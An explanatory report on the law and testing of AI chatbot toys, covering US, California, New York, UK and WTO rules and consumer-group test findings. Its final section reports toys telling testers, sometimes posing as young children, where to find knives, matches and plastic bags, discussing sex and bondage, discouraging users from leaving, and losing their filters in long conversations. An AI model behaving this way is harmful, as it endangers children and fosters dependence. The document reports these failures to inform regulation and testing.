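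FTC amendments that companies had to follow by April 2026 also require a company to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Sending the child's question to the model provider is arguably integral, because the bear cannot answer without it. The FTC does not consider AI training integral, so a toymaker needs separate parental consent to let its provider train on the conversations. COPPA applies to foreign services aimed at American children, and the US government has enforced it against a Chinese toymaker.

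A parent's consent does not make the bear's answers safer. The FTC's general authority over unfair or deceptive business practices applies more directly to what the bear says. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office, senators urged the agency to use this authority, noting that sellers often claim educational benefits without evidence. If the seller advertises the bear as safe for a three-year-old and the bear discusses fetishes, the FTC could challenge the advertisement without proving that the toy is physically defective, though it would still need to find the seller.

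### Radio authorisation

The bear's Wi-Fi chip gives the authorities a simpler reason to stop it. Federal communications law forbids anyone to import, sell, offer for sale or ship a radio device that does not comply with the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). For a Wi-Fi device, those rules require certification first. A recognised laboratory measures the device's radio emissions, and a certification body reviews the results and grants the authorisation. The device then carries an FCC ID, which anyone can look up in a public database. It is therefore illegal to import an uncertified bear for sale, regardless of what its AI says.

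Many makers of cheap devices buy a Wi-Fi module that is already certified. The label on the bear can then show the module's ID, although the finished toy must still meet the radio rules. An officer who looks up that ID will learn very little about the bear beyond its Wi-Fi module. A dishonest seller can also copy an ID from another product.

The FCC lets people import up to three devices for personal use, and someone buying one bear might rely on this exception. The seller would still have broken the law by offering an uncertified device to Americans. The FCC also refuses new authorisations for equipment on its national security list, which includes cameras from the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua.

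### What California has banned

California's SB 867, which Governor Newsom approved on 10 September 2026, bans toys that include a companion chatbot. The ban applies whatever answers the toy gives, so it avoids the argument about defects. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), no person may manufacture, sell or exchange such a toy, possess one with intent to sell it, or offer one for sale to a retailer. The ban expires on 1 January 2031.

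The act gives no start date. Under the state constitution, an ordinary statute takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day period from enactment, which here means 1 January 2027. toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) also gives 1 January. This act does not stop shops selling the bear in California this Christmas, but it has no exemption for old stock, so a shop with unsold bears on its shelves on 1 January will be breaking the law.

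A "toy" is any physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for children under 16 to play with. Because the definition includes "marketed", a maker cannot avoid it by writing 16+ in the instructions while showing a small child in the advertisement. A home camera isn't a toy because it isn't for play, and a child's tracking watch probably isn't one either.

SB 243, a 2025 California law, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, adapts its human-like replies to the user and can meet the user's social needs, for example by seeming human and keeping up a relationship across conversations. A toy bear that acts as a friend and remembers earlier conversations easily fits this definition.

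It is less clear whether the definition covers a bear that forgets everything when the child switches it off, and a maker might remove the memory for that reason. The definition also doesn't require generative AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026) reports that Mattel's scripted Hello Barbie could store details from a conversation and mention them weeks later, so a new doll like it might well be illegal.

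SB 867 keeps two exceptions that bear on toys:

- A stand-alone speaker that works as a voice-activated assistant is exempt if it neither sustains a relationship across interactions nor produces output likely to cause an emotional response.
- A bot in a video game is exempt if its replies stick to the game and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The game must use a screen.

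A maker could put a smart speaker inside a plush bear and call it an assistant, but the maker would struggle to show that the toy is unlikely to cause an emotional response.

### Suing a seller in Shenzhen

SB 867 gives no agency the job of enforcing the ban. It relies on SB 243, under which a person who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A parent could argue that paying $45 for an illegal toy is an injury. If a court agreed and counted each sale as a violation, 500 sales would cost the seller $500,000. The attorney general and local prosecutors could probably also act under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

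A court would almost certainly not apply the ban to a bear that the company in Shenzhen makes for the buyer in Lyon. The ban's text isn't limited to California, but California courts presume that state laws do not govern conduct elsewhere. The sale to Los Angeles, however, could expose the company to a suit in California. In *Herbal Brands v. Photoplaza* (2023), a federal appeals court held that online sellers could be sued in a state where they regularly sold and delivered physical goods. The sellers in that case were American, but the reasoning should extend to a foreign one.

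So the buyer could probably sue. Collecting the money would be much harder if the seller had no assets in the United States, and few lawyers would sue a Chinese trader over one bear. A shop or importer with property in California faces more risk from the act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that the California Retailers Association asked lawmakers to make retailers liable only if they "knowingly" sold a banned toy. The final text has no such condition, so a shop cannot defend itself by showing it did not know what was inside the bear.

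SB 867, a Californian ban, also gives federal customs officers no ground to hold the parcel. The bill does not mention import, and customs officers enforce federal law.

The ban covers making and selling but not running the server, so it doesn't apply to bears that families already own. SB 243 still applies to whoever makes the chatbot available. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Kumma's spoken descriptions of fetishes might not have broken that last rule, since they involved no images and arguably no direct instruction.

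### Is a ban better than a standard?

Supporters argue that nobody has shown that the guardrails work. In Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, the act's author describes the four years as a pause to write proper protections. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California told the Assembly committee that these toys imitate attachment, and that young children may not understand that they are talking to a machine. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, and the Assembly passed it by 74 to 1.

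Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the bill would ban a toy however good its filters and parental controls were, which leaves makers no reason to compete on safety. The think tank also fears that children will lose useful tutoring products, and that foreign companies will keep building the toys while careful Californian ones stop. It was responding to a draft that covered children up to 18 and did not say "physical", so the final version meets part of the complaint about tutoring software.

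Reason makes a good point about incentives. The argument that a ban allows time to write standards also looks weak, because SB 867 doesn't tell anyone to write them. But a violation of the ban would be easier to prove than a violation of a safety standard. Under the ban, the person suing must show that the bear is a companion, which a few days of conversation and the maker's own advertising could establish. Under a safety standard, they would have to show that its answers were dangerous, and a software update could change those answers before the hearing.

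### New York and Congress

New York has followed with a five-year ban on the sale of AI-enabled toys for children of 12 and under, online and in shops. Governor Hochul signed it on 24 November 2026, and it takes effect after 90 days, too late for the holiday season (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*).

The New York law is better suited to public enforcement. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that anyone was injured. The ban applies to anyone and expressly covers making, distributing and selling chatbot toys "in this state". But the enforcement clause lets the attorney general sue only "an operator", meaning a business that operates or provides the AI companion in the toy. A shop that only resells the toy unopened could argue that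 it does neither.

Other states have mostly regulated chatbots in general. The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026) counted at least ten that had passed laws on companion chatbots or similar AI by June. A Maryland bill to regulate AI toys died, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

Congress has passed neither of its two main bills on the subject. Congressman Blake Moore introduced a national ban, H.R. 8382 (*To prohibit the manufacture and conveyance of certain products for children*), in April. It would cover import as well as manufacture and sale, beginning 180 days after enactment, and would give customs a power over imports that the state bans do not.

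The other bill has advanced further but would do less. The U.S. Senate's *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (2026) would have researchers study AI toys and the agencies prepare a joint plan. The Senate Commerce Committee passed it on 5 August, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth-Murkowski Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children from Dangers of AI Toys* (2026). According to the same announcement, the CPSC told Congress that it lacks explicit authority to evaluate non-physical hazards.

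That admission may help the states, because federal product safety law overrides a different state standard only where both address the same risk of injury. To get California's ban struck down on this ground, a toymaker would have to identify a federal standard that covers a toy's conversations.

### The same bear in Britain

British toy law still resembles the EU directive it came from. The Toys (Safety) Regulations 2011 cover toys for children under 14 and include the same broad duty not to endanger users. An inspector in Manchester could use that duty against a toy that gives advice about matches, but would have the same difficulty proving the risk. Northern Ireland continues to follow EU product rules, so the new EU toy regulation will apply there from 2030 but not in the rest of the United Kingdom.

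Britain acted earlier than the EU on basic security. Since 29 April 2024, rules under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 have applied to most consumer products that can connect to the internet, including toys and cameras. They forbid universal default passwords. The manufacturer must also publish a way to report security flaws and state the minimum period for which it will supply security updates, though it can choose a short one. A statement of compliance must accompany the product, and importers and distributors also have duties. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. An inspector can check these requirements quickly, but they do not cover what the bear tells a child.

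The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 could eventually fill that gap. It sets no requirements for AI toys, but it lets ministers make regulations, including duties for online marketplaces, for products that could endanger people's health or safety in intended or foreseeable use. Ministers could therefore require conversation tests for talking toys without another act of Parliament. Until they do, British inspectors have a general safety requirement much like the EU's, but no equivalent of the EU's AI Act.

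## Writing an AI safety requirement that world trade law permits

Any rule that keeps the bear off a market also restricts trade, so an exporting country's government may object. Most trading countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) lets members set product safety rules but forbids them to favour domestic goods or to restrict imports more than necessary.

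These duties bind governments. The company in Shenzhen cannot bring a WTO case itself and would have to persuade China to bring one. It also could not use the agreement to challenge California's ban in an American court, because under federal law only the US government can challenge a state law on that ground. EU courts also rarely let companies rely on WTO rules. An inspector can therefore keep enforcing a rule that breaches the agreement until the government changes it, so the agreement matters mainly to the people who write the rule.

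A drafter can work through the agreement in this order:

| Provision | Question for the drafter |
|---|---|
| Annex 1 | Is the measure a technical regulation? |
| Article 2.1 | Does it treat imports no less favourably than similar products from home or from other countries? |
| Article 2.2 | Does it restrict trade no more than a legitimate aim requires? |
| Article 2.4 | Does it build on relevant international standards? |
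| Articles 2.9 and 2.12 | Could other governments comment on the draft, and do exporters have time to adapt? |
| Article 5 | Can foreign suppliers get their products tested on equal terms, and are the tests no stricter than necessary? |

### What counts as a technical regulation

A technical regulation is a mandatory document that lays down product characteristics or related production methods. In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), a dispute over a French ban, the WTO's Appellate Body, which was set up to hear appeals from panel decisions, held that the document must apply to an identifiable group of products, lay down their characteristics and be compulsory. A characteristic can be the absence of something. France in effect required products to contain no asbestos, and a rule that toys must contain no chatbot would have the same form.

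The definition has limits. In *EC–Seal Products* (2014), the Appellate Body held that the EU's ban on seal products, which made exceptions based on who had hunted the seal and why, did not lay down product characteristics. A rule that admitted toys according to who owned the AI model might fall outside the definition for a similar reason, but it would still have to satisfy the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on goods.

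### Equal treatment

A rule can breach Article 2.1 without mentioning where a product comes from. In 2009 the US Congress banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove and chocolate but exempted menthol. Nearly all the clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, while American factories made most of the menthol ones. Indonesia won *US–Clove Cigarettes* (2012), in which the Appellate Body found that the two kinds were similar products. It also found that both flavours mask the harshness of tobacco, which makes smoking more attractive to young people, so the aim of the ban could not explain the exemption. The United States argued that banning menthol would leave millions of smokers in withdrawal and create a black market, but those smokers could still have bought ordinary cigarettes.

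Under this reasoning, a panel first asks whether the rule puts imports at a competitive disadvantage. If it does, the panel asks whether the disadvantage comes only from a legitimate regulatory distinction, applied even-handedly. For example, a country that banned talking toy bears but exempted the talking robots its own factories make would need a safety reason for the difference.

In *US–COOL* (2012), Canada and Mexico successfully challenged a US law that required shops to label beef and pork with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Meat companies had to track animals by origin, and the cheapest way to do so was to buy only American ones. The Appellate Body accepted that shoppers may want to know where meat comes from, but much of the detailed information that producers had to collect never reached shoppers, because the labels were imprecise and restaurants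 and many processed foods were exempt. A duty to record every model, dataset and software supplier behind a toy would be easier to defend if an authority used the records.

### Restricting trade no more than necessary

The legitimate aims listed in Article 2.2 include protecting human health or safety and preventing deceptive practices, but other aims can also qualify. A panel considers how much the rule contributes to its aim, how much it restricts trade, and what would happen if the aim were not met. It usually then compares the rule with an alternative proposed by the complaining country. The alternative must restrict trade less, contribute as much to the aim, and be reasonably available.

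The United States passed this test in *US–Tuna II* (2012). US rules did not let sellers call tuna "dolphin-safe" if the fishing crew had caught it by encircling dolphins with nets, as much of Mexico's fleet did. Mexico proposed allowing a second label for tuna caught this way if an observer certified that no dolphin had died or suffered serious injury. The Appellate Body rejected this alternative because encirclement can harm dolphins in ways an observer does not see, so the second label would have protected dolphins less.

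The United States still lost on equal treatment because its rules were strict about Mexico's fishing method but addressed dolphin deaths from other methods in other waters less fully. The Appellate Body did not accept a revised version until 2018.

For AI toys, the outcome of any dispute about necessity would probably depend on how reliable guardrails are. If makers could show that guardrails reliably stop dangerous answers, a government would struggle to defend a total ban. Until they can, an exporting country has little it can propose as an equally good alternative to a ban.

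### Standards and advance notice

A government must use a relevant international standard as a basis for its rule, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. But *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) points out that the TBT Agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count. In the tuna case, Mexico relied on a definition from a regional dolphin agreement. The Appellate Body held that this was not an international standard, because countries could join the agreement only by invitation. Requiring an invitation would have been acceptable if any country that asked to join automatically received one.

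By August 2024 the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards bodies, had published 31 standards and was working on 36 more. Da Fonseca Azevedo considers AI standards so general that they leave governments a lot of discretion. For example, a standard for managing AI inside a company doesn't limit how often a talking toy bear may give a dangerous answer. For now, a regulator can set its own limit without departing from an internationally agreed one.

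That freedom comes with a duty to notify. If no relevant standard exists, or the rule departs from one, and the rule may significantly affect trade, the government must send the draft to other members while the text can still be changed. The EU notified its AI Act in November 2021, more than two years before adopting it. Other governments can then reply in writing. In *Comments from P. R. China on Notification G/TBT/N/EU/1145* (2025), China's national enquiry centre responded in October to draft changes to thirteen EU product laws, including the one on radio equipment. The European Union (2026) answered in February.

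Exporters also need time between the publication of the final rule and the date it takes effect. WTO ministers agreed in 2001 that this should normally be at least six months, unless that would defeat the rule's purpose. In the clove case, the United States allowed only three months and lost on that point as well. The panel also faulted it for not notifying the draft.

### Fair and proportionate testing

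Article 5 covers conformity assessment. A country must give foreign suppliers access to its procedures on terms no less favourable than other suppliers get in a comparable situation. The procedures must be no stricter than necessary to give the importing country adequate confidence that products meet its rules.

How confident a regulator needs to be that a product complies depends on the danger. Ko (2026), a South Korean trade ministry official writing in a personal capacity, explains in *Legal Challenges and Implications of the EU AI Act* that high-voltage parts or medical devices may justify stricter checks than an ordinary toy. If a supplier's own declaration gives as much confidence as a factory inspection or a repeat test, requiring the inspection or test may be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Ko bases this partly on *Russia–Railway Equipment* (2020), in which Ukraine complained that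 Russia had suspended certificates for Ukrainian equipment and would not send inspectors to factories in Ukraine. The Appellate Body held that whether suppliers are in a comparable situation depends on the facts, including whether the regulator can verify that their products comply. A toymaker that refused to give a laboratory access to its server might therefore not be in a comparable situation to one that cooperated.

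### State laws and the GATT exceptions

A national government is responsible at the WTO for its states' technical regulations. The US government must notify the WTO of these regulations, unless their content is substantially the same as that of a federal rule it has already notified. For the other duties in Article 2, it must take whatever reasonable measures are available to make states comply. The WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns*, a list from June 2023, includes objections from South Korea, China and Japan to a Washington State rule on chemicals in consumer products, which the United States had notified.

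Under the GATT, a government can defend an otherwise unlawful rule if it is necessary to protect human life or health, or public morals. The government must prove the defence and show that it is not using the rule for unjustifiable discrimination or as disguised protection. The TBT Agreement has no such general exceptions clause, so a government must raise safety reasons under Articles 2.1 and 2.2. The regulator's burden of proof is lighter there, because the complaining country must show that the rule restricts trade more than necessary.

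### Would California's ban survive?

SB 867 bans physical toys that include a companion chatbot, so it probably lays down a negative product characteristic, as the French asbestos ban did. California might reply that the chatbot runs on a server and the toy itself contains no forbidden part. That argument would be awkward for the United States because of its response to a Russian rule requiring sellers to install Russian software on complex devices. Russia denied that the rule was a technical regulation, but the United States answered that compulsory pre-installed software was a product characteristic (Lachmann 2025, *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*).

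The ban has a strong case on equal treatment because it applies to a bear made in Ohio as much as to one made in Shenzhen. Most of the toys it takes off the market may be Chinese, but that isn't a breach if the burden on them comes only from a legitimate regulatory distinction.

A complainant looking for an exemption like the one for menthol cigarettes would probably choose the one for stand-alone smart speakers. American companies sell the best-known speakers, but factories in Asia make many of them, and discrimination claims under WTO law generally depend on where a good was made, not on who owns the brand. The exemption also does not cover speakers that act as companions, so it fits the ban's aim much more closely than the menthol exemption did.

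Necessity is more open to dispute. A ban is about as restrictive as a rule can be, and SB 867 applies no matter how good a toy's guardrails are. China could propose compulsory safety tests or prior approval like the system Amazon has announced, but it would have to show that the alternative protected children as well as the ban does. France kept its asbestos ban under the GATT's health exception partly because careful handling of asbestos was of doubtful value as an equally protective alternative. The US ban on flavoured cigarettes also passed the necessity test, and the United States lost that case because the ban exempted menthol.

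California would have difficulty supporting its toy ban with evidence. Testers have recorded toys giving dangerous answers, but long-term harm from emotional attachment is still mostly a prediction. The ban expires in 2031, which helps a little because California can present the ban as a pause. It would help more if the act required someone to study the toys or write a standard before then.

The clearest weakness is the timetable, because California's ban starts only 113 days after the governor approved the act. The agreement allows a shorter interval for urgent safety problems, but California passed an ordinary statute rather than an urgency measure, which would have taken effect at once. A start date in mid-March would have avoided most of this problem. New York's ban gives exporters even less time, starting 90 days after signature. A complainant would also check whether the federal government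 gave notice of either bill while legislators could still amend it.

### Would compulsory domestic testing survive?

Suppose another country doesn't ban AI toys but requires every imported one to pass a conversation test in one of its own laboratories before sale. This requirement would be much more open to challenge under world trade law than California's ban, even though it looks milder.

Limiting the test to imports is probably enough to make it violate world trade law. A domestically made toy bear that uses the same AI model can give the same dangerous answers, so the country would have no safety reason to let it go on sale untested while testing the imported one.

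Extending the test to domestic toys would remove the open discrimination but leave the requirement to use a domestic laboratory. Article 5 bars governments from siting test facilities where they unnecessarily inconvenience applicants. Under Article 6, a government must accept foreign test results whenever possible, provided it is satisfied that they give equivalent assurance. The American system is an obvious alternative, since the Consumer Product Safety Commission already accepts foreign laboratories for tests on children's products.

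The country's one decent argument would be that a bear tested in Shenzhen may speak a different language from the bear sold in Lyon, or connect to a different model. But the rule could require any laboratory to test the version sold locally, in the buyers' language and through the server they will use. That would address the risk without making manufacturers ship samples across the world.

India's rules for toys come close to the invented rule. Its 2020 quality control order requires toys to have Indian certification, and a related import condition provides for laboratory tests on samples from incoming shipments. By June 2023, the United States, the EU and China had raised concerns about the order at the WTO. The issue had come up at nine earlier meetings, and the order was still in force.

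A country that wants to require conversation tests is more likely to comply with world trade law if it applies them to all AI toys, publishes the method and accepts results from any competent laboratory.

### Is the bear a good or a service?

Governments negotiated the TBT Agreement with physical goods in mind. An AI plush toy's hardware crosses the border once, in a parcel, but a server sends the toy's replies later. A separate WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), covers services.

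In *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, Sekine treats AI inside a robot as part of a good, and AI that provides education or information on its own as a service. Some products don't fit neatly into either category, such as AI navigation, which can come in a dedicated device or a phone app. A talking bear combines a good with a service, and Ko points to *Canada–Periodicals* (1997), in which the Appellate Body accepted that both the GATT and the GATS can apply to one measure.

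The result may depend on who supplies the toy's answers. In Los Angeles, an American company's model answers an American child, so part of the service may never cross a border, even though the toy is imported. In Lyon, the toy comes from China, but the answers may come from the United States. If France blocked the bear's server, the United States might have a stronger complaint than China.

The tests a safety requirement must pass depend on which treaty applies. Under the GATS, a country owes foreign suppliers market access only in sectors it has agreed to open, and it is not obvious which sector a talking toy belongs to. Ko also worries that if the TBT Agreement covers only the physical part, a government might notify its rule for the toy but not its rule for the server, although the server rule could matter more to exporters.

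### When an update outlasts the certificate

A laboratory certifies a product as it is on the day of the test. Ko argues that this makes Article 5 hard for an AI regulator to satisfy. If the regulator ignores later changes to the product, the certificate no longer gives adequate confidence, but if it demands a full new assessment for every small update, the procedure may be stricter than necessary.

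The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance. Ko doubts that providers of continuously learning systems can predict those changes. This matters less for a bear whose model stays fixed until the maker replaces it, because a rule could name the replacement as a trigger for new tests. When a product's specification changes, the TBT Agreement limits the new assessment to what is needed to restore confidence that the product still complies. A new model might justify repeating the conversation tests, but not the pull test on the bear's eyes.

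Demanding access to the model is also a problem because Article 5 limits requests for information to what the assessment needs and protects trade secrets. In some cases the AI Act lets the outside body that assesses a system inspect the trained model and its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Ko objects that someone with the parameters may still be unable to explain an answer, so the demand could expose a company's secrets and add little confidence. For a toy, it would be legally safer for a regulator to ask for a working sample and test access to the server.

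### Three readings of the AI Act

Legal scholars have reached different conclusions on whether the AI Act complies with WTO law, largely because they examined different parts of it. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, studied the banned practices and found that they could conflict with both agreements. That analysis is relevant to toymakers because one of the banned practices is exploiting a child's age.

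Sekine focused on services and concluded that the Act can be consistent with WTO rules, but only by relying on exceptions. The main difficulty is again necessity. Because the EU can keep a non-compliant system off its market, it would have to show that the Act contributes enough to its aims and that no less restrictive rule would achieve them. Sekine adds that treaties from 1994 may not suit this kind of regulation, even if the EU would win a dispute.

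Ko examines testing and certification, the part most relevant to a talking toy if its AI is high-risk. Ko finds considerable friction with Article 5 but attributes it mostly to WTO rules written for products that don't change, and wants WTO members to rethink those rules.

Ko's argument about updates is persuasive, but the one about transparency is less so. Ko suggests that governments may be unable to publish detailed assessment criteria for systems that change. A regulator can't publish every answer a talking toy bear might give, but it can publish the kinds of questions it will ask and the failure rate it will tolerate. Ko also questions the Act's demand for error-free and complete training data, but the final text requires this only "to the best extent possible", so the duty is hard to call impossible. The three studies identify points on which a complainant could challenge the Act, but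 none shows a clear breach.

### How governments complain in practice

Most complaints never become legal disputes. A government can raise a "specific trade concern" in the WTO's TBT Committee, even while the rule is still a draft. Other members can support the concern, and the regulating country replies. Members discussed 68 concerns at the June 2023 meetings, according to the WTO's *Members discuss cybersecurity, intangible digital products, raise over 60 trade concerns*.

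One of the new concerns that month came from China and addressed the EU's draft Cyber Resilience Act. No other member supported it. Chen (2024), in *The Impact of the EU Cyber Resilience Act on the WTO and International Trade*, describes what China argued at that meeting and two later ones:

- The scope was unclear, since people can download software from anywhere in the world.
- Makers might have to hand authorities a list of their software components, which could reveal trade secrets and help attackers.
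- Reporting a vulnerability within 24 hours was too demanding.
- Keeping security updates available for ten years made little sense for consumer products that do not last that long.
- Authorities could act on "non-technical risk factors", a term the draft did not define.

The last objection is the most serious in trade law. A non-technical risk might mean the maker's home country rather than a fault in the device, such as a weak password. China warned that this could become a cover for discrimination. The EU replaced a single 24-hour report with staged reports, a change that companies had also wanted. But Chen finds that the EU left many of the disputed provisions unchanged or changed them less than critics had hoped.

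A proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act would let the Commission designate whole countries as cybersecurity concerns and restrict suppliers linked to them, according to *Preliminary Thoughts on the European Commission Proposal for the Cybersecurity Act 2.0* (Van den Bossche, 2026). China took its objections to the WTO in May 2026, according to *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act* (Feng, 2026). The Third World Network reports that China has also raised them in the WTO's services council. A toy regulator that excluded all Chinese AI models would face the same complaint, but it could avoid this by setting the same conversation test for every model.

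China had already raised a concern about the AI Act in March 2022. It asked the EU to narrow the definition of AI and to drop authorities' power to see source code. According to da Fonseca Azevedo, the EU replied that its definition built on one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and that an authority would need to give reasons and show that access was necessary. China later stopped asking for a new definition, but Lachmann sees little sign that the exchange influenced the Act. China had also called the requirement for error-free data unrealistic, and the EU did soften that requirement. Others had criticised it too, so it is impossible to say how much China's complaint contributed.

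Lachmann counted 47 concerns about digital products in the TBT Committee up to summer 2025, more than half of them since 2020. The United States raised or joined in raising 25 and China 21, while smaller developing countries hardly took part. Members repeat some concerns as a matter of routine. Between 2017 and November 2025, they raised China's encryption and cybersecurity laws more than 25 times each, often just referring back to earlier statements.

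Governments sometimes drop measures that other countries have complained about. At one meeting, the United States welcomed Spain's withdrawal of a draft labelling decree and India's decision to rescind quality control orders for some chemicals, according to Business and Maritime West Africa. A regulator who notifies a draft requirement early will hear objections while it is still easy to change.

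### What happens when a government loses

If a country loses a WTO dispute and keeps its rule, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs on the losing country's goods, including goods unrelated to the dispute. The ruling itself does not strike down the law or compensate a toymaker. In 2015 WTO arbitrators allowed Canada and Mexico to retaliate against US meat-labeling rules by about US$1 billion a year in total, and within weeks Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork. But in the clove dispute, Indonesia settled in 2014, and the United States kept both its ban and the menthol exemption.

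The threat is weaker now because the WTO's Appellate Body can't hear appeals. It has had too few members since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A country that loses before a panel can appeal "into the void", which leaves the ruling without legal force. If China challenged California's ban and won before a panel, the United States could appeal to keep the ruling from taking effect.

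The EU cannot escape a Chinese complaint so easily. The EU and China both belong to the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose members send appeals to arbitrators instead, so a dispute between them would end in a binding decision, as Van den Bossche notes. Britain joined in 2025. A European or British drafter therefore has more reason than a Californian one to worry about losing. China could also retaliate without waiting for a ruling, as it has threatened to do over the Cybersecurity Act proposal. Every government is more tempted to do this without a working appeal system.

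### What mutual recognition can and cannot do

Governments can avoid some disputes about testing through mutual recognition agreements, in which each side accepts test results or certificates from approved bodies in the other's territory. The EU and the United States made one in 1998 that covers telecommunications equipment, among other goods. The EU's trade agreement with Canada has similar terms for toys, so an approved Canadian laboratory can certify a toy for sale in the EU.

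These agreements normally recognise the other side's testing but not its safety standards, so the laboratory must still test the toy against EU rules. A toy that is lawful in Canada is not automatically lawful in France. The agreements save the maker a second test, and the importing country does not have to inspect every laboratory itself.

Mutual recognition agreements would do little for AI toys at present. Two governments can't recognise each other's conversation tests until both have such tests and trust the laboratories that run them. Da Fonseca Azevedo mentions national security and distrust of foreign technology as obstacles to agreements on AI. Neither the EU nor the United States has a mutual recognition agreement on toys with China, where many of the bears come from. Either could still approve individual Chinese laboratories on its own terms, as the United States already does for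 physical toy tests. Neither arrangement would affect sellers who never send their bears to a laboratory.

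## Testing whether an AI device is safe to sell

An authority needs evidence of what the Lyon bear says before acting on it, but toy-testing laboratories have no agreed way to collect that evidence. Consumer groups have done most of the practical testing so far.

### Why lead is easier to test than conversation

US rules allow at most 100 parts per million of lead in a children's toy and 90 in its paint, according to *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the US PIRG Education Fund's yearly survey of toy hazards (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). A laboratory dissolves a scrap of the toy, measures the lead concentration and compares it with the limit. A second laboratory should get nearly the same result, as with the pull test on a toy bear's eye.

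Conversation is harder to test consistently. A language model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, and the software usually picks among the likelier ones partly at random. Murray and colleagues found that toys did not always give the same answer to the same question, and they describe their published answers as only a sample. A reply also depends on what came earlier in the conversation, so a toy that answers "Where are the matches?" safely in the first minute may not do so in the twentieth.

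Lead also has a legal limit, but nobody has agreed on what counts as a bad answer from a toy. In PIRG's tests, Grok, a plush rocket that the company Curio makes for ages 3 to 12, refused most questions about dangerous objects but suggested looking for plastic bags in a kitchen drawer. That answer is harmless for a 12-year-old packing lunch, but a 3-year-old who followed it could suffocate. Murray (2024), in *Teresa Murray Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that physical toy standards already vary by type of toy and age group. A conversation test would also need different pass marks for different ages.

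### What the consumer groups found

PIRG bought four toys in 2025: Grok, FoloToy's Kumma bear, a wheeled robot for ages 5 to 10 called Miko 3, and a small plastic robot called Robot MINI. Robot MINI could not stay online long enough to test. PIRG asked the other three about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. It also looked at parental controls, privacy and features that keep a child talking.

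Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to dodge questions about sex, drugs and violence or refer the testers to an adult, although Kumma often gave some information first. They did worse on questions about household objects. Miko 3, with the user's age set to 5, suggested that matches might be in a kitchen drawer or near the fireplace. Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. In longer conversations, Kumma discussed sex in detail and brought up ideas the testers had not mentioned.

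Two of the three toys sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving. An authority could measure this fairly easily by saying goodbye to a toy fifty times and counting the replies that discourage leaving. The count would document a design feature that might encourage dependence, though it wouldn't prove that children become dependent on the toy.

Common Sense Media tested three AI companion toys, Miko 3, Curio's plush Grem and Bondu, for its January 2026 assessment. Its researchers created accounts for ages 6 to 13, asked prepared questions and played freely with the toys. They rated 27% of the outputs as unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm, drugs and unsafe role play.

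That percentage is a share of the toys' outputs, not of conversations or children, and it includes replies to questions that researchers chose because they were difficult. It also combines content of very different severity under the group's own rating scheme. Although the assessment covers toys for ages 3 to 12, none of the test accounts was for a child under 6.

In a Common Sense Media poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. The group concludes from its own tests that the actual rate is much higher. Parents may well be missing some cases, since 33% were unsure whether it had happened. But the poll figure is a share of families and the test figure is a share of outputs, so both could be right.

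PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. Two of them, the GoLabs panda and a plastic bunny from Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items, Daily Voice reported. The result is good evidence about those two toys but weak evidence about the market, because even if PIRG had picked the seven at random, two failures would be statistically compatible with about 4% to 71% of AI toys having the same problem.

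Alilo markets its bunny for children as young as 3. PIRG got sexual answers from it in 2025, and that December the company told NBC News it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". A year later the bunny gave advice about bondage equipment and suggested places to look for bleach, knives and batteries. PIRG concluded that whatever Alilo had changed was not enough.

After FoloToy's fixes, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations in the 2026 tests, even long ones. This suggests that a small company selling a $99 bear can build decent guardrails, though a few conversations aren't enough to measure how often those guardrails would still fail.

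Among the toys that failed, the panda's and the bunny's filters became less reliable as conversations went on. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could also degrade over long exchanges. One likely reason is that the maker's standing instructions become a smaller share of the text the model processes as the conversation grows. A child who talks to a toy all afternoon may therefore encounter weaker safeguards than a tester who asks ten questions.

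### What the toys recorded

The three working toys in the 2025 test listened in different ways. One recorded only while the tester held down a button. Another waited for a wake word and kept recording for ten seconds after the tester stopped speaking. The third listened all the time, which the researchers discovered when it joined a conversation nearby.

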